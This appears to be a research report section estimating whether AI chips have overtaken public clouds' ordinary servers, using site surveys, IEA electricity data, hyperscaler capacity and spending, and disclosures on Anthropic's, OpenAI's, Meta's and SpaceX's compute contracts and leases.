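Sites under construction keep pace with the extrapolation until 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned site in Epoch AI's November ranking, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of that year, or about 2.7 GW with a 20% allowance for cooling. The extrapolation implies 2.25 GW by then. No site in the ranking reaches a third of the 9 GW extrapolated for 2030, but this is weak evidence against that figure, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, and the largest sites have gone from empty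 land to operation in under two years. The older cluster table, which has looser criteria for including planned sites, lists a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi for 2030.

Projections for single sites can also change a lot. In June, Epoch AI expected a data centre in Cedar Rapids to set a new record in late 2027. In October, it cut the site's projected computing power from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

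"Trends in AI Supercomputers" suggests that chip production and investment could probably keep up with its extrapolation to 2030, and that power is the likeliest obstacle. The projected nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial facility uses. The paper suggests that companies might respond by spreading a training run over several sites. If that becomes common, the size of the largest site will be a weaker indicator of who can train the largest models.

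### The growing share owned by companies

The survey's ownership finding seems the most relevant to the hosting comparison. Companies' share of the surveyed computing power rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The true shift may have been larger, since companies publish less about their clusters.

But those companies include the public cloud providers, so the companies' share would have risen just as much if every new cluster had been built for a public cloud. The rise shows that companies overtook governments, but not whether AI developers were leaving the clouds.

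### Sorting the largest sites

Epoch AI's newer records list owners and users separately, so the sites can be roughly sorted. The table below covers the 14 sites listed in the June 2026 edition as running with at least 200,000 H100-equivalents. The categories are not Epoch AI's.

| Category | Sites | H100-equivalents (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Private: the owner is the only user | Meta Prometheus; Meta Jeffersonville | 960 |
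| Dedicated: a cloud company owns the site and one customer uses it | New Carlisle and Madison (Amazon, for Anthropic); Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,410 |
| Shared: the owner and at least one customer use it | Fairwater Wisconsin, Fairwater Atlanta and Goodyear (Microsoft, with OpenAI); Colossus 2 (SpaceX, with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor) | 1,590 |
| Private or dedicated, depending on whether SpaceX is a cloud company | Colossus 1 (SpaceX, for Anthropic) | 280 |
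| Not enough information | Google's Pryor, Columbus and New Albany; DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia | 1,020 |
| Total | 14 sites | 5,260 |

About 18% of this capacity is clearly private. Another 27% is at dedicated sites, and the hosting comparison counts these as public cloud. Counting them as private instead would raise the private share to 45%, so for the largest sites, classification affects this share far more than any plausible measurement error.

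Five of the 14 sites, with a quarter of the capacity, can't be classified. Colossus 1's classification depends on the definition used, and the records for the other four are incomplete. For the three Google sites, they list only Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, although Google's chips also serve its products and cloud customers. For the Malaysian site, they list no chip owner or user. The records are even less complete for smaller sites. Of the 39 sites of any size running in June, 22 have no usable information about who uses them.

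The records show who uses the shared sites, but not how much each user uses. The private share of the 14 sites could therefore be well above 18%, even if all the dedicated sites count as cloud.

In October Epoch AI listed Meta as both the owner and the user of the Cedar Rapids data centre, but marked both entries as speculative. If both are correct, this new private site would have about as much computing power as Meta's whole fleet had at the end of 2025, which could shift the balance between private clusters and public clouds.

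### Site surveys and chip counts

Surveys are much better than chip counts at showing where computing power is and how quickly companies can add it. Satellite images also provide a check that doesn't depend on the owner's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that researchers can't rely on permits and company publications alone, and that images could help verify future agreements on AI. The method works in countries where companies disclose little. For example, Epoch AI used it to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

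A large site may not be a single large cluster. Epoch AI's definition of a data centre doesn't require a network between the buildings, and several users can share one site. Outside observers can see the chillers on a roof but can't tell which chips work together on one model.

The largest sites are also a poor guide to the total. New Carlisle, the largest at the end of 2025, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, between 2% and 3% of the world's AI computing power. The sites that surveys miss are likely to differ from those they find. Epoch AI looks for the largest data centres first and generally includes a site only if it should reach about 100 MW of IT power, so it will undercount the chips of companies that spread them over many small sites.

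Adding up the known sites also gives a misleading growth rate. Epoch AI's records covered an estimated 26% of the world's AI computing power in March 2026 and 44% in September. Even if nobody had installed any chips in those six months, the better coverage would have raised the recorded total by about 70%.

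## Measures of total data-centre capacity and public-cloud size

Chip counts and site surveys cover only the AI side of the workload comparison. The public clouds' general-purpose servers have to be estimated from figures for data centres as a whole and for the companies that run them.

### Operations per second

The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 have a combined peak of:

20 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^22 operations per second

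A general-purpose server with two processors can do roughly 10^13 32-bit operations per second, or about four times as many 8-bit operations. It would take about 1 billion of these servers to match the AI chips at 8 bits. Comparing 8-bit operations on the chips with 32-bit operations on the servers raises the estimate to about 4 billion.

It falls much further for servers with matrix units, which are circuits built for the multiplications that AI models need. Intel has put them in its main server processors since 2023, and each core can do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. A server with two 56-core processors running at 2 GHz therefore peaks at:

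2 × 56 × 2,048 × 2 × 10^9 ≈ 4.6 × 10^14 operations per second

About 87 million such servers would match the AI chips.

Electricity limits how many servers there can be. Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). If a server draws a modest 400 watts on average, 4 billion servers would use half the world's electricity, and 1 billion would use eight times as much as all data centres did. The figure of 87 million servers with matrix units is more plausible, but at 400 watts each they would use about 305 TWh a year, slightly more than all the world's servers used in 2025. That total was about 290 TWh, including servers with AI chips, based on the IEA's average of around 60% of a data centre's electricity going to servers.

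Public clouds own only some of those servers, and many are too old to have matrix units. AI chips are therefore ahead in operations per second, even on assumptions that favour the servers, though operations per second is a poor unit for comparing workloads.

### AI's share of data-centre electricity

In 2023 there was no good figure for AI's share of data-centre capacity. *Compute at Scale* described splitting the industry into AI and non-AI parts as infeasible, because one site could host both, and reported that sites used only for AI training were uncommon. It estimated that the whole industry drew about 45 GW of power, but for AI it gave only market-research estimates in dollars, which put AI infrastructure at about $30 billion and the data-centre market at about $250 billion. The ratio is 12%, but it isn't a true share, because definitions of the AI market varied and the data-centre figure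 left out chip production.

A constant draw of 45 GW comes to 394 TWh over a year, close to the IEA's figure for 2024. The IEA has since begun to report AI-focused data centres separately. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, while consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030 and consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple. In a presentation for the IEA, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) projects that conventional data centres will grow by 40% over the same five years.

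These numbers are enough to work out the AI-focused part. If it was *A* in 2025, then:

3*A* + 1.4 × (485 − *A*) = 950

This gives an *A* of 169 TWh. Dividing by 1.5 gives the figure for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres (TWh) | 113 | 169 | 508 |
| Other data centres (TWh) | 302 | 316 | 442 |
| Total (TWh) | 415 | 485 | 950 |
| AI-focused share | 27% | 35% | 53% |

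Rounding in the inputs affects the 2030 figure most. If "triple" means between 2.8 and 3.2 times and "40%" means between 35% and 45%, the AI-focused share in 2030 could be between 47% and 60%.

AI-focused sites used about a third of data-centre electricity in 2025, and under the IEA's projection they would use as much as conventional sites around 2029. In that projection, growth in their electricity use falls from 50% a year to about 25%. If it stayed at 50% and conventional sites grew at the projected 7%, AI-focused sites would overtake them in 2027. The IEA expects slower growth because memory chips, gas turbines, transformers and grid connections are all in short supply. However, its satellite tracking shows that "AI factories", the newest purpose-built sites, more than tripled their capacity in 18 months, so growth in that part of the industry had not yet slowed.

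*Compute at Scale* also predicted that total capacity would probably grow by no more than 40% a year, even if demand for AI exploded. That prediction still holds if electricity use is a fair guide to capacity, because the AI boom has so far raised data centres' total consumption by only 17% in a year. AI-focused sites can grow by 50% while the total grows much more slowly, because they started as a small share of it.

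An AI-focused site can also contain ordinary servers, and some AI chips run in conventional data centres. The IEA's 2025 projection avoids both problems by comparing types of server. In it, electricity use grows by 30% a year in accelerated servers, which contain AI chips or similar processors, and by 9% a year in conventional ones. Accelerated servers account for almost half of the total increase to 2030, and conventional servers for around 20%. Those shares and growth rates imply that accelerated servers used a little under 70 TWh in 2024 and conventional servers about 155 TWh. The two types would use equal amounts of electricity around 2029, which agrees with the estimate based on types of site.

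But both estimates compare AI with all ordinary computing, including the server rooms of banks, hospitals and government offices. The workload comparison should include only ordinary computing in public clouds, which is a much smaller amount.

### Hyperscale capacity and public-cloud capacity

Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* divides the world's data-centre capacity by the type of company that uses it. At the end of 2025, hyperscalers had 48%, in buildings they own or lease. Sites that other companies run for themselves had 32%, down from 56% in 2018, and the remaining 20% was colocation space that hyperscalers don't use. Synergy forecasts that in 2031 hyperscalers will have 67% and companies' own sites 19%, which leaves 14% for colocation.

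The hyperscale share has risen quickly from 44% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*. Synergy expects hyperscale capacity to more than triple by 2031, which would more than double total capacity. Companies' own data centres would grow by at least a quarter even as their share falls, and Synergy thinks generative AI is giving them a boost after years of almost no growth. By contrast, in its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), the property company JLL expects this kind of capacity to shrink by 6% in the Asia-Pacific region as companies move to the cloud.

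"Capacity" here means electrical power. Digitalisation World's *Hyperscale data centre count hits 1,136* describes Synergy's measure of hyperscale capacity as megawatts of critical IT load, the power a site can supply to its computing equipment. A half-empty hall can therefore have the same capacity as a full one. Capacity can also be well above actual use. JLL expects the industry to add nearly 100 GW between 2026 and 2030, which it says will double the world total. That suggests about 100 GW already exists, while the IEA's 485 TWh a year equals an average draw of 55 GW. Some of the gap may come from differences in what each organisation counts, but data centres also keep spare capacity and rarely run at full load.

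Synergy also measures each segment differently. It studies the hyperscalers' data centres directly, tracks more than 320 colocation companies, and estimates companies' own sites from hardware sales. A shift of one or two percentage points between segments may therefore mean little, but the fall from 56% to 32% is far too large to come from the method.

The 48% includes capacity that is not public cloud, since the 21 companies in Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* include the largest operators in search, social media, online shopping and gaming. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 58% of hyperscale capacity, or about 28% of all data-centre capacity, but they use part of it themselves. Meta has the next largest share, followed by Alibaba, Tencent, Oracle, Apple and ByteDance. The 48% also presumably excludes some public clouds,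 such as neoclouds that rent space in colocation buildings.

Analysts usually measure the public cloud in revenue. Customers spent $107 billion on cloud services in the third quarter of 2025, up from $68 billion two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*. Amazon had 29% of the market, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% and all the neoclouds together 2.5%. These shares are a poor measure of computing power, because cloud bills can also cover storage, databases and software, which neoclouds sell much less of. CoreWeave is only one of the neoclouds, yet Epoch AI estimates that it owned over 4% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

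### AI chips against the clouds' ordinary servers

The IEA's and Synergy's figures can be combined to give a rough size for the clouds' ordinary computing. If hyperscalers use electricity in proportion to their capacity, they used 48% of 485 TWh in 2025, or 233 TWh. Epoch AI's five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. If 71% of the AI-focused electricity was also theirs, it came to 120 TWh, and their ordinary computing used the rest:

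233 − 120 = 113 TWh

AI-focused data centres worldwide used 169 TWh, about 50% more than the 113 TWh. That figure is too high for the public clouds alone because it includes search engines and social networks, though counting smaller cloud companies outside Synergy's list would partly offset this.

The weak point is the assumption that electricity use is proportional to capacity. For their ordinary computing to match AI, hyperscalers would have to use about 60% of all data-centre electricity, rather than 48%. They may well run their equipment harder than a hospital runs its server room, which would raise their share. But they use a much smaller share of their electricity for cooling, which would lower it. The IEA puts cooling at about 7% of the electricity at an efficient hyperscale site and over 30% at some companies' own sites. A 60% share is therefore possible but looks high.

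The other assumption, hyperscalers' share of AI electricity, matters less. AI would still be slightly ahead if that share were as low as 40%. On this evidence, AI had probably overtaken the public clouds' general-purpose servers in electricity use by 2025, several years before it could make up half of the whole industry.

### ABI Research's forecast for cloud companies

A forecast from the market-research firm ABI Research seems to contradict this. In *Neoclouds Will Need to Partner with ISVs to Propel Enterprise AI Adoption*, Gergs (2026) predicts that AI will overtake older workloads at cloud companies between 2031 and 2032, and that capacity for AI will grow from 832 MW in 2025 to 30,973 MW in 2035 "across all types" of cloud provider.

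The starting figure of 832 MW can't cover all cloud companies. It is less than OpenAI alone reported using that year, and the same note gives neoclouds 2.7 GW of active capacity in 2025. ABI Research's *The State of Neocloud* (2025) forecasts a similar end point, nearly 31 GW of active AI capacity in 2035, for neoclouds only, so the 832 MW is almost certainly a mislabelled neocloud figure. It looks low even for neoclouds, since CoreWeave alone had 850 MW in December 2025, although ABI may have used an average for the year or an earlier date.

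The crossover date does not come from the mislabelled series. *Forecasting Data Center Capacity Increases in the AI Era* (Gergs and Saadi, 2026) gives ABI's figures for cloud companies of every type. These companies had 24.4 GW of active IT power in 2025, excluding colocation, and AI's share is forecast to rise from 38% in 2026 to 51% in 2031 and 64% in 2035. ABI Research's *Where Is AI Data Center Demand Growth Being Driven?* (2026) puts the AI portion at 11.5 GW in 2026 and 43.6 GW in 2031.

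Dividing the AI capacity by its share gives the total, and the remainder is the capacity for older workloads:

- In 2026 the total is 11.5 ÷ 0.38 = 30.3 GW, of which older workloads take 18.8 GW.
- In 2031 the total is 43.6 ÷ 0.51 = 85.5 GW, of which older workloads take 41.9 GW.

ABI therefore expects the clouds' ordinary computing to grow by about 17% a year, more than doubling in five years. The crossover date depends heavily on this growth rate. The IEA projects growth of 7% a year for conventional data centres, and at that rate AI would overtake ordinary computing at cloud companies in 2028 or 2029. The clouds should grow faster than the average, because other companies are still moving work to them from their own sites. But 17% a year would be rapid growth for servers that need the same scarce power as AI chips, and ABI doesn't explain in its published summaries where the demand would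 come from.

ABI's figure for AI also seems low. The chips that vendors had sold by October 2025 imply 16 to 21 GW of IT power, and most belong to the kinds of company that ABI covers. One possible reason is that ABI's "active" capacity excludes equipment that companies have installed but not yet put to use. Another is that ABI's figures are inconsistent in scope. Its figures by country and region add up to about 20 GW of AI capacity in 2026, not 11.5 GW, and ABI Research's *Hyperscaler Data Center Capacity to Surge More Than 6x by 2035* attributes the 24.4 GW to hyperscalers alone. The published growth rates also don't match the capacity figures. Going from 24.4 GW to 147.1 GW in ten years requires growth of about 20% a year, but Gergs and Saadi give 27%, while ABI Research's *Active Data Center IT Capacity by Workload* (2026) gives 23.8% and puts the crossover earlier, between 2030 and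 2031.

The data are too loose for the forecast to support a particular year. The forecast is also narrower than the workload comparison, because it leaves out AI chips that cloud companies don't own. Still, the 18.8 GW for older workloads is useful as a second estimate of the clouds' ordinary computing. The AI chips sold by October 2025 would need about the same power, and most of them would have been running by early 2026. This puts the crossover slightly later than the IEA and Synergy figures do. Together, the two estimates suggest that AI overtook the clouds' general-purpose servers in electricity use in 2025 or 2026, though this could easily be off by a year or so either way.

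### Spending

Capital expenditure by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. Most of this goes on data centres, but the share spent on AI is less clear because the totals also include spending on ordinary servers.

The growth in hyperscalers' capital expenditure allows a rough estimate of AI's share of it. Synergy Research Group reports that this spending rose by almost 180% in three years, to $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That implies about $51 billion a quarter in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. If spending on everything except AI had stayed at that level, AI would account for the other $91 billion, or 64%. If other spending had grown by 10% a year, AI's share would be about 52%, and at 20% a year it would be 38%.

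These estimates treat all spending in 2022 as non-AI, although some of it was already for AI, so they are probably a little low. Synergy's total may also include things unrelated to computing, such as Amazon's warehouses. If so, AI's share of spending on computing alone would be higher. AI probably accounted for more than half of hyperscalers' new investment in computing by late 2025.

That is a share of new purchases rather than of the existing stock, but Microsoft has given a hint about its own stock. Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2025 that the company would increase its AI capacity by over 80% that year and roughly double its total data-centre footprint over the next two years. Doubling in two years means growing by about 41% a year. For both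 statements to be true, AI would already have to be about half of Microsoft's total capacity if its ordinary capacity weren't growing, or a little over a third if ordinary capacity were growing by 20% a year. These estimates are rough, because Nadella didn't say whether "footprint" meant power or floor space and the two periods don't match exactly. They do fit the other evidence that AI takes up a large part of a leading public cloud's own capacity.

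## Company disclosures on who uses and controls the clusters

Cloud companies sometimes disclose the size of their fleets, but rarely who uses them. The AI developers that rent the machines have disclosed more. The fullest source is the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering, published on 26 October 2026.

### Who used the chips at the end of 2025

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have published its computing capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely measure IT power only, but sees a 10% chance that they include cooling and other overheads.

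To convert the power into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI works out how much IT power each type of chip needs. An H100's share of a typical server is 1,275 watts, and other equipment adds about 14%, which makes 1,453 watts. A GB200, a Blackwell chip worth 2.53 H100-equivalents, needs 2,090 watts. Based on Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI infers that OpenAI had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for each Blackwell chip. That mix gives:

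(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) = 4.01 ÷ 4,240 watts ≈ 945 H100-equivalents per MW

At that rate, 1,900 MW is 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model, which includes some older and less efficient chips, gives 1.74 million. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two estimates are further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

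Epoch AI has published estimates for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (millions) | 90% interval | Where most of the chips came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's own fleet |
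| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's own fleet |

The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity. But the memo's figure for Anthropic was about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. To explain this gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that it uses cheaper chips.

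The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab depend mostly on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips. Epoch AI assumes that each lab gets about half. The split affects a ranking of AI developers but not the hosting comparison, since the chips Meta uses to select Instagram content are just as private as those it uses to train language models.

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, between 38% and 51% of the AI computing power then running. OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.9 million of these, nearly all owned by cloud companies. Counting those chips as private, because each served a single developer, would raise the rough estimate of the private share from 27% to about 42%.

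Even who uses a cluster can be unclear. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, which may take up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI does not count this computing. OpenAI does not control these chips, and it has received no share of the revenue from them since the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic rented

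The simplest explanation is cost. A gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity typically costs at least $50 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. At that price, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have cost about $95 billion and Anthropic's about $70 billion. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.5 billion.

Both companies could spread the cost over several years by renting, while the cloud companies raised the money. Suppliers also had a stake in their customers' growth. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also buy its products.

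Anthropic describes the drawbacks of renting in its prospectus. The same three companies compete with it, so they could put their own need for chips first. They could also learn about Anthropic's business from how it uses their machines.

### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a group of data centres that Amazon built to supply Anthropic, using Amazon's Trainium chips. Its main campus, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 of these chips and over 600 MW of IT power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the campus then grew by 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026. Amazon's site in Mississippi had another 200,000 or so at the end of 2025, though the evidence that Anthropic is its only user is weaker.

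Anthropic's contract with Amazon gives each company strong leverage over the other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes this minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

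Rainier, a dedicated cluster, counts as public cloud in the hosting comparison. But other Amazon customers can't rent its chips while Anthropic has them, and Anthropic can't easily move elsewhere.

### The Colossus rentals

SpaceX, by contrast, moved from using its clusters itself to renting them out. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The agreement runs until May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. After further deals, Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month when SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which the two companies expect in December 2026. Neither side can give notice until initial periods end in January and March 2027.

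Google also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch AI thinks these are probably Blackwells, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100s and put the price at nearly $3,300 a month per H100-equivalent. The AI start-up Reflection has a contract for $150 million a month.

That price gives a rough estimate of how much compute SpaceX has rented out. Anthropic's original $1.25 billion a month would pay for about 380,000 H100-equivalents, which is consistent with a contract for all of Colossus 1 and a small part of Colossus 2. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would have about 940,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Google and Reflection brings the total to nearly 1.3 million, or over 70% of the 1.75 million at the two sites in late November. The share could be lower if Anthropic pays more per chip than Google.

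A company that rents out most of its chips looks a lot like a cloud company, and SpaceX's prospectus describes the first deal with Anthropic as a cloud services agreement. But with the 90-day notice period, SpaceX could take back much of the capacity within months, and Anthropic could leave just as quickly. Newmoney, a Greek business site summarising Financial Times reporting, says an investor familiar with Goldman Sachs's forecasts expects Anthropic to start cutting its SpaceX rentals in the second half of 2027.

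### Meta's rented capacity

Meta owns one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips, but since late 2025 it has also signed contracts to rent more. The reported deals are worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, $10 billion with Google, $3 billion with the neocloud Nebius and perhaps $20 billion with Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that they total $7–8 billion a year if the Oracle deal lasts six years, as the Google deal does.

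Little of this capacity was running at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show only two customers that each brought in more than 10% of its revenue, and Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's annual average. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta rented 91,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 25% chance that it rented none.

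At Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.34 per H100-equivalent per hour, $7.5 billion a year would rent about 640,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the fleet Meta owned at the end of 2025. In the hosting comparison, all of this rented capacity would count as public cloud, although Meta would use it for the same kinds of work as its own chips. Meta's computing can therefore grow without private clusters growing. Epoch AI adds that Meta may begin selling some of its own capacity, which would make it both a customer and a provider.

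### Anthropic Direct

By the middle of 2026 Anthropic could afford to depend less on cloud companies. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it is arranging for about a dozen large data centres in North America, built to its specifications and filled with chips that it leases itself. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its computing investment.

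Anthropic will own almost none of this, at least at first, as other companies supply each part:

- **Land and buildings.** Several of the developers, including Hut 8 and TeraWulf, come from bitcoin mining and already had sites with grid connections. TeraWulf has leased out about 401 MW in Kentucky for 20 years. In August 2026 Macquarie (2026) announced a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, to build data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Funds that Macquarie manages will own it together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic has also held early talks about leasing up to 1 GW directly from a developer that Apollo, an investment firm, controls, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*.
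- **Power.** Partners usually secure this along with the site. But Anthropic has also taken over orders for more than 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, relates.
- **Chips.** Most are Google TPUs, which Broadcom supplies. Big Sky, an investment vehicle that Apollo runs, agreed in June to buy the first 875,000, with a combined power of almost 1 GW. Anthropic will lease them for about $7.2 billion a year and can buy them after five years for $95. It has agreed to lease another 3.5 GW of TPUs from Broadcom.
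- **Finance.** Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are putting up $63 billion for a second company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Google guarantees the leases on the buildings that will hold its TPUs.

Forlini reports lease commitments of $125.2 billion in rent over five years, while Tom's Hardware and Newmoney report about $161 billion. The lower figure probably covers only the additional 3.5 GW, because the difference of about $36 billion matches five years of rent on Big Sky's chips at $7.2 billion a year. Both figures exclude interest, and both appear to cover the chips but not the buildings or electricity.

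The programme's appeal is its price. All 4.5 GW of leased chips would cost Anthropic about $32 billion a year, or $7 billion per gigawatt. Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, estimates that a gigawatt from SpaceX costs about $30 billion a year on the terms of the first deal, but that price includes the building and power.

The two prices are easier to compare after adding a rough allowance for the site and electricity to the lower one. Hut 8 borrowed $3.25 billion at 6.2% to build a 245 MW site, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Repaying that over 20 years would take about $1.2 billion a year. Electricity, including for cooling, would add about $0.6 billion a year at a typical wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. These costs bring the lower price to roughly $9 billion per gigawatt, still less than a third of SpaceX's price. Part of the difference is what Anthropic pays for immediate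 access and the option to give up the capacity on short notice.

### River Bend

The 245 MW site, River Bend, near St. Francisville, Louisiana, shows how many companies a direct lease can involve. Hut 8 is the developer. Fluidstack, a neocloud, leases the campus on Anthropic's behalf and will operate it. Google guarantees the lease, Big Sky is buying the chips, and Anthropic will lease and use them.

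Workers began preparing the land in February 2026, and about 1,300 are now building around the clock. Hut 8 plans to hand over the first hall in spring 2027, and Anthropic should have its first computing capacity there in the second quarter. The whole site will draw 330 MW, with 245 MW available for the computers.

River Bend's computing power is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's earlier conversion for Anthropic's TPUs, 600,000 chips or 1.4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, would give it about 340,000 H100-equivalents. But Big Sky is buying 875,000 chips for almost one gigawatt. If those are also TPUv7s, the same ratio of chips to power would give River Bend about 490,000 H100-equivalents. A likely reason for the gap is that Big Sky's power figure covers only the chips, while Epoch AI's includes servers and networks. In that case, the lower estimate is better.

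The hosting comparison classifies clusters by who owns or leases the chips, so River Bend will count as a private cluster even though a neocloud, Fluidstack, holds the lease on the building. Anthropic leases the chips from a financing company rather than from Fluidstack.

### Commitments and operating capacity

Anthropic's reported spending commitments have risen quickly. Forlini reported $542–567 billion, based on the October prospectus. An amendment on 2 November listed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, plus $150–175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. A second amendment, on 10 November, raised the main figure to $900.9 billion. Part of the rise comes from Anthropic filling in a table of obligations it had left blank in October, so the increase over those two weeks doesn't measure new contracts.

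Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun, but it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the previous six months (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Its compute commitments total $900.9 billion and extend to 2045, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Payments for the year to September 2027 are $70.7 billion (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

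For now, Anthropic relies heavily on computing capacity it can rent quickly. Its computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes about half of that to short-term contracts.

A widely repeated projection shows Anthropic's capacity rising from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. Parekh attributes it to Measured AI, a newsletter on AI data centre construction. It is not Anthropic's forecast, and Tom's Hardware notes that the October prospectus gives no figures in gigawatts. The 2025 figure matches the estimate in OpenAI's memo.

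Anthropic's spending is roughly consistent with the early part of the projected path. In 2025 OpenAI paid $16.3 billion for an average of about 1.25 GW, or $13 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 3 GW. Steady growth from 1.4 GW to 5 GW over the year would pass 3 GW in mid-August, midway through that quarter. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 would pay for an average of 5.4 GW, compared with about 6 GW on the projected path. The price could easily be wrong, because Colossus costs more per gigawatt and Anthropic's TPUs and Trainiums probably cost less.

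The later part of the projection is less certain. Parekh says Anthropic has committed to rent or lease about 15 GW in the coming years, so the 2028 projection assumes that its suppliers will deliver nearly all of it on time.

Parekh also compares these figures with Microsoft's entire Azure cloud, which he says, without giving a source, ran at about 5 GW at the end of 2023. That is 11% of the 45 GW that *Compute at Scale* estimated for the whole industry that year, a plausible share for one of the largest clouds. On Parekh's figures, Anthropic could reach Azure's 2023 size at about the end of 2026. But Azure has grown since 2023, and much of Anthropic's capacity is inside clouds, including Azure itself, so this would not mean that a private developer had overtaken a public cloud.

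### How much of Anthropic's capacity stays with the clouds

The contracts that Tom's Hardware lists can be sorted by whether a cloud company supplies the chips. The categories below are not Tom's Hardware's.

| Type of contract | Suppliers | Value ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale, Lambda | 355 |
| Cloud, if SpaceX is a cloud company | SpaceX | 121 |
| Direct lease or purchase of chips | Broadcom, AMD | 181 |
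| Unclear | Google and other suppliers of TPUs | 125–150 |
| Total | | 782–807 |

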